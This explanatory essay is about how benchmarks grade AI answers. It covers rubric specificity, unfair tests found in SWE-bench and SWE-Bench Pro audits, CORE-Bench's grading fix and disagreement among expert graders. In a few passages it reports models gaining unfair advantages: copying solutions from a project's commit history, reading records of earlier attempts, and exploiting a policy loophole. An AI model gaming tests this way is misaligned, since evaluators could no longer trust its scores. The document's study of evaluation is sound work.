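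The solution is to measure every difference from the original reference answer and set a single margin for all the allowances combined. An instruction to accept anything "within 0.5% of 384,400 km" does this, but "ignore small differences" doesn't specify which answer to measure from.

### Detail, extra content and other correct answers

D gives the Moon's nearest and farthest distances but no average, so it is more detailed than the reference in one respect and less detailed in another. A range is arguably the best short answer, because the question includes the fact that the distance varies.

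A common rule is that an answer may be more specific than the reference but not less. The 2022 work on answer equivalence uses a similar standard. Sekharan and colleagues call it asymmetric because an answer can pass by expanding or improving on the reference. They chose a symmetric standard for their own judge, so an answer loses marks for a meaningful addition as well as for an omission.

Graders should usually ignore extra content if it is true and doesn't change the answer. A reply that gives the right distance and the right reason, then adds that the Moon is slowly receding, should pass. E should fail because it gives that fact as the reason. A reply that answers correctly but adds that the Moon is larger than Mars is harder to grade. It still meets the distance criterion, so penalizing the mistake requires a separate criterion for false statements. A reply that gives two distances and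 lets the reader choose should fail, because otherwise models could pass by listing guesses.

An answer can be correct without meaning the same thing as the reference. Suppose the reference says that the Moon's distance from the Earth varies because its orbit is elliptical. Someone might answer instead that the Earth is not at the centre of the orbit. That is arguably a better explanation, because the long axis of the orbit is only about 0.15% longer than the short one, so the distance would hardly change if the Earth were at the centre. A judge that looks only for the reference's meaning could easily reject this answer.

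*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of altered logic puzzles with strict grading instructions. In one puzzle, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting any of its fur wet, and the reference answer is that the dog is bald. The instructions allow paraphrases and neutral extra detail but treat other plausible explanations, such as a frozen river, as irrelevant. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report about 96% agreement between their judge and people who applied the same rubric. Strict grading is much fairer when a question has only one good answer, and they also rewrote 43 open-ended puzzles to narrow the possible answers. The new version of the dog puzzle asks whether it was more likely that the river was frozen or that the dog was bald.

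Sekharan and colleagues compared the two standards on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, about half of which are supposedly unanswerable from the accompanying passage. When a model's answer failed exact match, a language model judge scored it in two ways. For reference meaning, the judge received only the reference answers and the model's answer. For passage support, it received the passage and the question but no reference, and scored whether the answer was complete and supported by the passage.

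| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match score | 85.21 | 86.66 |
| Score with credit for reference meaning | 92.81 | 91.67 |
| Score with credit for passage support | 97.96 | 98.02 |
| Non-matching answers to answerable questions | 888 | 599 |
| Accepted on both standards | 310 | 242 |
| Accepted on passage support only | 536 | 321 |
| Accepted on reference meaning only | 5 | 5 |
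| Accepted on neither | 37 | 31 |

Gemini scores higher than Claude on exact match, Claude scores higher on matching the reference's meaning, and the two are nearly level on whether the passage supports the answer. Of Claude's answers that did not exactly match the reference, the judge accepted 35.5% as having the same meaning as the reference and 95.3% as supported by the passage. The amount of detail seems to explain most of that gap. More than half of these answers were rated partially equivalent, meaning they overlapped with the reference but left out or added something meaningful.

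The passage-support standard may be too generous. The judge applying it accepted over 90% of the models' answers to questions labeled unanswerable. Either many of those labels are wrong or the judge accepts unsupported answers too easily, and no person checked which. A judge without a reference answer can accept correct answers that the designer never thought of, but its accuracy then depends on how well it understands the passage.

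### A different but sound method

CORE-Bench, which rejected the answer "96.12", has become a standard example of unfair grading. Claude Opus 4.5's score on it rose from 42% to 95% within days, but grading accounted for only part of the increase. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, written by the benchmark's own team, the score first rose from 42% to 78% when Claude Code replaced the team's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. Correcting the grading then raised the score to 95%.

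The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists scores of 42.22% with the standard scaffold, 77.78% with Claude Code, and 95.5% with Claude Code and corrected grading. Changing the scaffold therefore added 35.6 points, or two thirds of the increase, and correcting the grading added 17.7 points, or one third. The split might have been different if the grading had been corrected first, because the leaderboard gives a corrected score only for the Claude Code run and the original 42% may also be too low. Claude Code does not raise every model's score, since the older Opus 4.1 scored 51% with the standard scaffold and 42% with Claude Code.

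The numerical fault came from a sensible design. The team had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall 95% of the time. For three runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the usual formula is *m* ± 4.97*s*. If a program gives the same result every time, *s* is zero and the interval contains only that result. This would explain why the grader required every decimal of "96.124991…".

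Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader rejected valid interpretations. Opus 4.5 also often used a correct technique that differed slightly from the one the team expected. These faults affected eight tasks in all. The team checked the model's answers to those tasks by hand and marked them correct. It removed a ninth task because the original paper's code downloads data from a web address that no longer works. The leaderboard's percentages are consistent with 45 tasks, so removing the ninth task accounts for less than two points of the increase.

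When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and the faults were much less apparent because there were so few correct answers to reject. The team concluded that automatic grading had worked for about the first 80% of the benchmark, but the last tasks needed checking by hand.

Anthropic advises grading what an agent produced instead of the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that designers didn't foresee. But graders can't always separate the two. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better outcome. Anthropic presents this as a creative solution, while an airline might well call it a failure. The right grade depends on whether the task was to help the customer or to apply the policy as intended.

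The grader of a mathematical proof has to judge the reasoning, not just the conclusion. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reviewed 17 solutions on which its automatic checker disagreed with GPT-5.4, and found the checker wrong on 13. The checker had rejected three sound solutions, including one that used a valid argument by analogy but didn't spell it out as fully as the checker required. It had accepted ten that left out an important step, though most of them followed an approach that could have worked. A skipped step is valid variation if the intended reader can easily fill it in, so a grader needs to know who that reader is.

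### When competent people disagree

Experts sometimes disagree even when they apply the same written criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether replies to medical questions met specific criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Nearly every case had two graders, so any verdict on a split case agrees with one physician and contradicts the other. Even a perfect judge could therefore match individual physicians on only about 89% of verdicts (100% minus half of 22.5%). GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.71 against the physicians, whose agreement with each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme.

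Differences in how lenient physicians are explain little of this disagreement, since the physician's identity accounts for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion accounts for at most 7% of the variation in disagreement. Missing information matters more. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the questions by type of uncertainty. Disagreement was 28.0% when the question lacked context or was ambiguous, 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Physicians can presumably agree that a reply should admit what medicine doesn't know, but they fill in a patient's missing details differently.

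Even so, these labels explain only about 3% of the variation. Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell how much of the rest was inconsistency, because no physician graded the same case twice. They cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw a borderline case again gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

A yes/no verdict also hides how sure people are. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three causes of differing verdicts: people interpret the task differently, make mistakes, and have to choose one verdict when they consider several reasonable. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a criterion has several valid interpretations, so a grader may find more than one rating correct.

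Suppose 100 people grade D on the criterion "gives the distance". Twenty think it clearly passes, 20 think it clearly fails, and 60 find both verdicts defensible. If 80% of the undecided choose "pass" when they have to pick, D passes by 68 to 32. If only 20% do, D fails by the same margin, although nobody's opinion of the answer has changed. A judge could match the group's view exactly and still appear wrong because it resolves doubtful cases the other way.

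Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend asking people to select every verdict they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for its use. They tested five commercial models as judges of toxic language. The judge that looked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for more than one reasonable verdict.

Asking for all reasonable verdicts also helps to show why people disagree. If most graders of D select only one verdict, but half choose "pass" and half choose "fail", they are probably reading the criterion differently. Changing it to "gives an average distance" or "gives a correct distance or range" should make them agree, which would show that the criterion was vague. If people still select both verdicts after such a change, or experts who agree on what the criterion means still reach opposite conclusions,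 there is probably more than one defensible verdict. If the same person changes their verdict from one day to the next, the cause may be neither a vague criterion nor a second defensible verdict. On HealthBench, part of the remedy is to add information to the question, because a more precise criterion can't supply a patient's missing history.

Agreement after a rewrite doesn't prove that the new criterion is right. Graders could all agree on whether an answer states "384,400 km", and they would then all fail B and C. When a case has more than one defensible verdict, a benchmark can keep the full spread of human verdicts, as Borgohain and Mariathas suggest, so that siding with a minority of experts doesn't count as a plain error. It can also drop the question, as Lelièvre and colleagues did when reviewers found more than one defensible answer. Dropping such questions makes the scores easier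 to interpret, but the benchmark no longer tests how models handle them.

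## How specific a criterion should be

How narrow a criterion can safely be depends largely on where its details came from.

### A scale of specificity

Here are four criteria for the distance in the Moon question, from the least specific to the most.

| Type of criterion | Example | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| General quality | "The distance is accurate." | Depends on the judge |
| Shared by many questions | "Every quantity is within 1% of its accepted value, in any unit." | A, B, C, D, E |
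| For one question | "Gives an average distance within 0.5% of 384,400 km, in any unit." | A, B, C, E |
| Copied from one answer | "States 384,400 km." | A, E |

E passes the last three because they cover only the distance, and its mistake is in the reason.

Each step down the table moves work from the judge to the person who writes the rubric. To apply "accurate", the judge has to know the distance to the Moon and decide how much error to allow. The shared criterion sets the allowed error, but the judge still has to know the distance. With the criterion for one question, the judge only has to convert units and compare two numbers, which even a weak model can do. The copied criterion doesn't need a judge, since a text search can apply it.

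The criterion writer's mistakes also affect the grade. If the criterion requires an average, D fails no matter how capable the judge is. If it requires "384,400 km", B and C fail too.

### General and specific criteria on medical questions

*RubricRAG* compares the first three types of criterion with no rubric at all, using medical questions from HealthBench. In each test, the judge had to score a good answer above a bad one. Physicians wrote the good answers, and a Qwen model wrote the bad ones by answering the same questions to fit criteria from other, randomly chosen questions.

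The judges were Qwen models of several sizes. Without a rubric, they gave each answer a single score. The general rubric had five criteria: accuracy, communication quality, completeness, context awareness and instruction following. The next rubric had 37 criteria that HealthBench shares among many questions, and the most specific rubric used the criteria that physicians wrote for each question. With a rubric, the judges checked one criterion at a time, and their verdicts were combined into a weighted score.

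Question-specific criteria did best, and the 37 criteria shared across questions also did better than no rubric. Judges using coarser criteria often passed both answers, which produced many ties.

The design probably favoured specific criteria, because a model that writes to another question's criteria can produce a fluent medical answer that looks accurate and complete but misses what the patient needed. Only a question-specific criterion identifies what is missing. An answer that covered the right points but got a dose wrong would test something different. The number of criteria also varied, and five equally weighted yes/no verdicts allow only six totals, so some of the ties may come from having few criteria rather than vague ones.

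Specific criteria can be good for comparing answers but too strict for a pass mark. The physicians' answers earned only about 37% of the available points when a small Qwen model graded them against the question-specific criteria. Some of the lost points may be due to the model's grading errors, but many of the criteria ask for things a good answer could leave out. For a question from a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit, one criterion awards seven points for saying that water, walking and light pressure may help if labour is prolonged. Another deducts ten points for "irrational measures", including light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. A reply could easily earn the seven points and lose the ten with the same sentence.

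Models tend to write general criteria when they are given only the question. For the same patient, Qwen3-14B wrote criteria such as acknowledging uncertainty "where appropriate". Scores from rubrics like this had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores from the physicians' rubrics. When the model also received physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions, its criteria became more specific and the correlation rose to as much as 0.55, but more of the criteria repeated each other.

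### Copying criteria from a good answer

A quicker way to get specific criteria is to copy them from a good answer to the question. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. This answer is good.
2. It has a particular feature, such as the figure 384,400 km.
3. A grader can check for the feature cheaply and reliably.
4. Every good answer has the feature.

It follows that the grader should fail any answer without the feature.

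The writer usually has good evidence for everything except the claim that every good answer has a particular feature. One good answer shows that an answer can have the feature and be good, but it provides no evidence about answers the writer hasn't seen.

A feature is sufficient if every answer that has it is good, and necessary if every good answer has it. A criterion accepts some bad answers if the feature it requires isn't sufficient, and rejects some good ones if the feature isn't necessary. Matching the whole reference answer, as exact match requires, is sufficient but rarely necessary. Matching a fragment such as "384,400 km" can be neither, since answer E contains it but is wrong as a whole, and answer B is right without it.

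Copying a feature into a criterion is safe when a good answer must have that feature. If other programs already call a function by a certain name, the function has to keep that name. Similarly, if a question asks for a specific word, such as the Swahili grammatical term in the Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark, the answer has to contain that word. In other cases, the simplest check is to try to describe a good answer that lacks the feature. For the Moon question, a good answer could use miles.

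Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution that passes every grader, because it proves that the task is solvable and that the graders work as configured. But the solution can't reveal a criterion that is too narrow, because if the writer copied the criteria from it, it will pass them all, however narrow they are.

### Software tests as copied criteria

The best evidence about copied criteria comes from programming benchmarks. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from open-source projects. Each task is based on a problem that a user reported and a developer fixed. The developer submitted the fix and new tests in a pull request (a proposed code change), which the project accepted. The model receives the problem report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix without seeing the new tests. It succeeds only if its fix passes both the new tests and the project's older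 tests.

The criteria are the new tests, which the developer wrote to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that such tests can be too strict because nobody meant them to judge every possible solution.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for descriptions that left out too much. Three people reviewed each task and one objection was enough to flag it, so these figures are probably too high.

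In one task, a user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. To pass, a solution had to issue a warning that the setting was deprecated, in the exact words the developers had chosen while discussing their own fix. The report didn't mention a warning, and the model couldn't see the discussion.

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI produced with the SWE-bench team, keeps 500 tasks from the original benchmark. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The new set has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones.

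#### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tests were the cause, OpenAI audited the 138 of 500 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

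OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. Tests in 35.5% of the tasks were "narrow", enforcing implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. Tests in another 18.8% were "wide", checking for functions that the description hadn't mentioned. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

A typical narrow test comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user wanted its diagrams to show the types written in the code. The original fix included a helper function, `get_annotation`, which the new tests import by name. A solution that draws correct diagrams but gives its helper a different name fails at the import, before the tests check any diagrams.

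The example of a wide test concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in a mathematics library. The original pull request fixed three problems with the function, and its tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one, a missing root of zero. Models often fixed that problem and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected, which a strong model often failed. Unfair tests are one reason a strong model fails, so tasks with unfair tests were more likely to be selected. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. The true share is higher if any of the other 362 tasks also have faulty tests, which is possible because o3's success on them shows only that their tests accept o3's solutions.

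Models do pass some tasks of this kind, so the 82 tasks don't necessarily limit scores to 83.6%, just above the 80.9% that models had reached. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One required a new parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the description. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the project had added a parameter of that name. A criterion copied from one solution therefore gives an advantage to models trained on that solution.

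METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found far fewer unfair rejections. Project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, reviewed 31 solutions to 27 SWE-bench Verified problems. The tests had rejected a valid solution to one of the 27 (3.7%).

The two results are compatible. With only 27 problems, the 95% confidence interval runs up to about 19%. The measures also differ, because METR counted the problems on which the tests had actually rejected a valid solution, while OpenAI looked for tests that could reject one. A test that requires the name `get_annotation` does no harm if every model happens to choose that name.

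#### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated these by running the code and inspecting the project, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Both counts leave out any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

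OpenAI sorts the faults into four kinds.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce details that the prompt doesn't specify | False rejection |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests enforce requirements that a model couldn't reasonably infer | False rejection |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False rejection |
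| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass | False acceptance |

The engineers identified low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. In both reviews, most of the broken tasks had a fault that leads to false rejections. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description called for one space, but the hidden test required two.

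OpenAI now labels narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompt". The second label places the fault in the prompt instead of the tests, but a designer can correct either. The `nthroot_mod` task would be fair if the description covered all three problems, or if the tests covered only one.

About a quarter of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro had a fault that tends to reject correct solutions, not counting tasks with low test coverage, which are easy to pass. If those faulty tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 75%, but the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The best model must therefore have passed some of them. It may have guessed the hidden details or already known them. According to The Decoder, the firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied the solution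 from the project's commit history, the record of changes to its code.

Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, tried to measure the error rates directly. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. A language model judge decided whether each solution worked. By that standard, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. For DeepSWE, the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%. Datacurve gives slightly different figures for SWE-Bench Pro, 25% and 8%.

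These figures are less precise than 900 independent attempts per benchmark would give, because all the attempts at a task go through the same tests and one bad test can distort the results of 30 attempts. If the tests rejected 24% of every model's correct solutions, a model that solved everything would score 76%, but the best score was 80.3%. The rejection rate must therefore be lower for the best models, or lower across the whole benchmark than on those 30 tasks.

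Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that the company's own benchmark has 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks. Cognition and OpenAI both had an interest in the result, but Cognition attributes grading errors to the same causes as OpenAI does, including tests that look for exact error messages or function names.

Other researchers can't easily work out how much the faults changed each model's score. OpenAI released its annotations for all the tasks it screened in 2024, but Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the company published its SWE-Bench Pro findings without labels for individual tasks. Ganhotra wants leaderboards to list the hidden requirements in their tests and to give a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark.

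### What a grader may require

A grader should require only what the task description states or plainly implies. That rule would have prevented most of these false rejections. Anthropic has a similar rule, that everything the grader checks should be clear from the description.

| Requirement | In the task description? | Fair? |
|---|---|---|
| A bug fix must not break other features | Plainly implied | Yes |
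| Fix the same bug where it recurs in related code | Implied, if the code makes it apparent | Usually |
| Fix two other bugs in the same function | No | No |
| Call a helper function `get_annotation` | No | No |
| Save a script in one particular place | No | No, unless the project has an obvious place |
| Exceed a score that the agent was told to reach | Contradicts it | No |
| Use two spaces where the description has one | Contradicts it | No |

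In the Terminal-Bench case, the tests need the script to be at a known path, so adding the path to the task solves the problem without making the real work easier. Adding the name `get_annotation` to the pylint task would be a worse solution, because it would dictate how the model organises its code. It would be better for the tests to check the diagrams, which are what the user wanted.

In the METR case, the grader required a score of more than the threshold, so it failed a score exactly equal to the threshold. No reading of the instructions could justify that grade, and changing "more than" to "at least" in the grader would correct it.

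"Plainly implied" is harder to apply, and it depends on what the model can see. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI gave its investigating agents the whole project, because nearby code and the project's conventions often settle what a short description leaves open. So a requirement can be fair even if it appears nowhere in the prompt. But it is also easy to think a detail is implied when it isn't, since almost any detail looks obvious to someone who has read the reference solution. It is safer to ask people who have seen only what the model sees whether the detail is implied.

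Some designers want to test whether models can infer what users leave unsaid. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) includes "thoroughness" criteria, which cover what a model should be able to work out from the instructions and the existing code. In one example, the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code, and the same bug exists in a parallel part. A thorough programmer would fix both. In the `nthroot_mod` task, by contrast, the hidden tests covered other problems that the description gave no reason to look for.

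More than 20 developers wrote the FrontierCode tasks for projects they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours per task. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, so the designers didn't simply treat the accepted code as the standard. This much care is necessary because some criteria are "blocking", and a solution that fails one scores zero.

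The new version has 43% more blocking criteria, and scores on it are lower. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5%, and Kimi K3's fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The tasks also became larger, so it isn't clear how much of the fall is due to unstated requirements.

The alternative is to spell everything out. Cognition quotes a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that specifies the name of the package to build, the folder to work from, the features to leave out and the speed to reach. Such a task can be graded fairly, but it measures how well a model follows a detailed specification, while users often write two sentences and expect the model to work out the rest.

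The rule also does not prevent false acceptances, because a test that checks nothing satisfies it. To catch incomplete answers, a grader should also check everything important that the description asks for, which low-coverage tests fail to do.

On the Moon question, the rule favours answer D, because the question neither mentions nor clearly implies an average. A fair criterion would be "gives an average distance within 0.5% of 384,400 km, or the nearest and farthest distances within 1% of 363,000 and 405,000 km, in any unit". This is more detailed than the criterion that rejected D, but it accepts more good answers. A specific criterion can allow valid variation if it lists the acceptable alternatives.

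### Grading the result or the steps

When an agent takes many steps to complete a task, a grader can check the result, the steps or both. A criterion that requires a particular series of steps is usually copied from one solution, and Anthropic generally advises against using one.

Checking the result isn't enough when the procedure also matters. If an agent refunds a genuine customer without verifying their identity, the database shows the money paid and the ticket closed, just as it would after a proper refund, but an agent that skips this check could pay a thief next time. Anthropic's example of grading such a task requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation, and it checks the state of the database separately.

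Anthropic's example for a programming task also requires the agent to read the relevant files, edit one and run the tests. Requiring these steps is harder to defend, because an agent can fix a security flaw correctly without running the tests. Anthropic uses both examples to illustrate everything a grader could check, and notes that programming tasks usually need only tests of the code and a rubric for its quality.

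To tell the two cases apart, a rubric writer can ask whether anyone could reasonably object to a correct result that the agent reached without the step. A bank or shop that issues a refund could object to a missing identity check. The same applies to laboratory work if skipping a safety procedure could have injured someone, even though nobody was hurt.

Even when a step matters, its criterion should be no narrower than necessary. "Verifies the customer's identity before issuing a refund" is enough to prevent a refund to the wrong person. A fixed script that also says when to look up the order, read the policy and send the confirmation adds requirements without making the refund any safer. The script allows only one of the 120 possible sequences of these five steps, while the identity criterion allows 60. Many of those 60 would be odd, but a separate criterion can exclude any that would do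 harm.

The rule about stated and implied requirements also applies to steps. The grader can require an identity check if the agent's instructions include one. Otherwise, the designer should add it to the instructions before penalising an agent for skipping the check.

Checking the steps can also show that a correct result doesn't demonstrate the ability being tested. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading the records of earlier attempts. Some models similarly copied solutions from the commit history on SWE-Bench Pro. A programmer at work would be right to check the commit history, so a criterion that forbids it would penalise a sensible habit. Removing the solution from the history solves the problem without adding a criterion.

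Steps are also useful for partial credit. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately, and Anthropic recommends that scores reflect the difference. These steps can earn points without being required, so an agent that reaches the right result another way can still receive full marks. The grader needs the transcript to check any of these steps.

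## One overall judgement or many separate checks

Once a designer has decided what an answer must do, the judge can assess the answer as a whole or check it piece by piece, which is called decomposition. Decomposition involves three choices that the designer can make independently.

| Choice | On the Moon question |
|---|---|
| Split the rubric into criteria | One criterion for the distance and one for the reason, in place of "answers correctly" |
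| Split the answer or the reference into claims | The judge lists the statements in one of the two texts and looks for each in the other |
| Send each criterion in its own call | Two requests to the judge, instead of one request that covers both criteria |

A judge that gives one overall score may still be applying a detailed rubric, because it can read ten criteria in one call and return either ten verdicts or a single score.

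### How errors add up

Suppose that an answer must pass all of ten criteria, and that the judge has a false rejection rate *r* of 5% on each. If the errors are independent, a fully correct answer passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, so about 40% of fully correct answers fail. For *n* criteria,

share of fully correct answers that fail = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

With 20 criteria, 64% fail. To keep the share at 5% with ten criteria, *r* has to be about 0.5% on each.

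If the grader averages the ten verdicts instead, the same errors lower the average score of fully correct answers by only five points, to 95%. The standard deviation across these answers is about seven points.

A pass mark below ten out of ten also reduces false rejections, but it lets faulty answers pass. The table assumes that the judge's false acceptance rate is also 5%.

| Rule | Fully correct answers that fail | Answers with one real fault that pass |
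|---|---|---|
| All 10 criteria | 40% | 3% |
| At least 9 | 9% | 65% |
| At least 8 | 1% | 93% |

A lower pass mark makes sense only if an answer that fails any one of the ten criteria is still good enough, which is not the case if one of them is "does not recommend a fatal dose".

An *r* of 5% is optimistic for many tasks. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three judges with experts on 100 samples. The judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time when the experts found a criterion unmet, but they were stricter about what counts as met, probably because they treated partly met criteria differently. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge running in Autorubric on RiceChem, a set of chemistry students' answers with six to eight yes/no criteria per question. The judge got 78.0% of verdicts right, or 80.7% with five graded examples in the prompt. If *r* were 20% on each of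 seven criteria, and the errors were independent, an all-or-nothing rule would fail 79% of fully correct answers.

#### Correlated errors

Errors on different criteria are rarely independent, since a judge that misreads an answer may fail it on several criteria at once. If the judge wrongly fails the same 5% of fully correct answers on every criterion, only those 5% fail the all-or-nothing rule, instead of the 40% that fail when errors are independent. If half of each criterion's errors are shared in this way and the other half are independent, about 25% fail. The average score is 95% in all three cases, but when all errors are shared, 19 answers in 20 score 100% and the rest score zero.

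Correlation therefore makes an all-or-nothing rule less harsh, but it makes an average less reliable because the errors cancel out less. If every pair of criteria has an error correlation of *ρ*, then *n* criteria are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, ten criteria are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, twenty are equivalent to 4.2, and no number of criteria is equivalent to more than five.

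Different judges also make the same errors, which limits how much a second opinion can help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three language model judges with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. On Jev's 84 most confident wrong verdicts on graded scales, the language models repeated the mistake 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. Human raters had disagreed on many of these cases, so some of the verdicts may not be mistakes.

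Suppose a second judge rechecks every rejection on the ten criteria. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, the share of fully correct answers that fail drops from 40% to 2.5%. If it repeats 96% of the false rejections, the share drops only to 39%.

#### Overlapping criteria

When two criteria cover the same thing, an answer loses marks twice for one fault. Suppose the Moon rubric gives equal weight to the distance and the reason. Answer E gives the wrong reason and answer F gives the wrong distance, so both score 1/2. If someone adds the criterion "all figures are accurate", F falls to 1/3 and E rises to 2/3. The distance now makes up two thirds of the score, although nobody chose that weight.

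Under an all-or-nothing rule, F fails either way, but the extra criterion still does harm because it gives the judge another chance to reject a good answer.

### Claims in the answer and claims in the reference

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested whether splitting a text into claims makes a judge more accurate. The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to label the candidate "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported". An answer that was correct but left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. Zhang compared four designs, each of which used a single call:

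- Answer claims: the judge lists the claims in the candidate answer and checks each against the reference.
- Overall: the judge applies a rubric covering correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, without listing claims.
- Reference claims: the judge lists the claims in the reference and checks whether the candidate covers each one.
- Both: the judge lists and checks the claims on both sides.

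Three datasets supplied 200 questions each. Each question had two candidate answers, one of which was an exact copy of the reference. In TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the other candidate was a wrong answer, typically one of those misconceptions. ASQA has ambiguous questions whose references cover several readings, and QAMPARI has questions with many correct answers. In both, the other candidate contained only the first half of the listed answers, so it was true but incomplete.

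The table gives each design's accuracy, with the average number of tokens per call (input and output) in brackets. Zhang ran only two of the designs with Sonnet 4.6.

| Dataset and design | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, answer claims | 97.5% (336) | 97.75% (285) | 96.25% (295) | 97.5% (354) |
| TruthfulQA, overall | 97.0% (365) | 96.75% (292) | 93.0% (309) | 94.5% (382) |
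| TruthfulQA, reference claims | 98.5% (327) | 97.25% (286) | 95.5% (296) | – |
| TruthfulQA, both | 98.0% (431) | 98.0% (378) | 96.75% (397) | – |
| ASQA, answer claims | 77.75% (570) | 56.5% (475) | 55.0% (505) | 71.5% (588) |
| ASQA, overall | 85.0% (493) | 72.0% (410) | 69.75% (424) | 81.0% (507) |
| ASQA, reference claims | 97.5% (631) | 93.25% (526) | 86.75% (547) | – |
| ASQA, both | 90.0% (852) | 80.25% (701) | 75.5% (738) | – |
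| QAMPARI, answer claims | 97.5% (803) | 92.75% (676) | 95.25% (599) | 96.25% (786) |
| QAMPARI, overall | 99.25% (511) | 99.75% (420) | 99.25% (423) | 99.5% (521) |
| QAMPARI, reference claims | 99.5% (862) | 99.5% (701) | 99.75% (689) | – |
| QAMPARI, both | 98.25% (1,258) | 98.75% (981) | 99.25% (896) | – |

On ASQA, listing the answer's claims was worse than an overall judgement for every model and used more tokens. Listing the reference's claims was 12.5 to 21.3 points better than an overall judgement and used 28% to 29% more tokens. On QAMPARI, listing the reference's claims used 63% to 69% more tokens and gained almost nothing, because the overall judgement was already nearly perfect. On TruthfulQA, listing the answer's claims did slightly better than an overall judgement, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four models.

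The exact copies were easy for every design, so the ASQA differences come from the incomplete answers. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of these as incomplete when it listed the answer's claims, but 87% when it listed the reference's claims.

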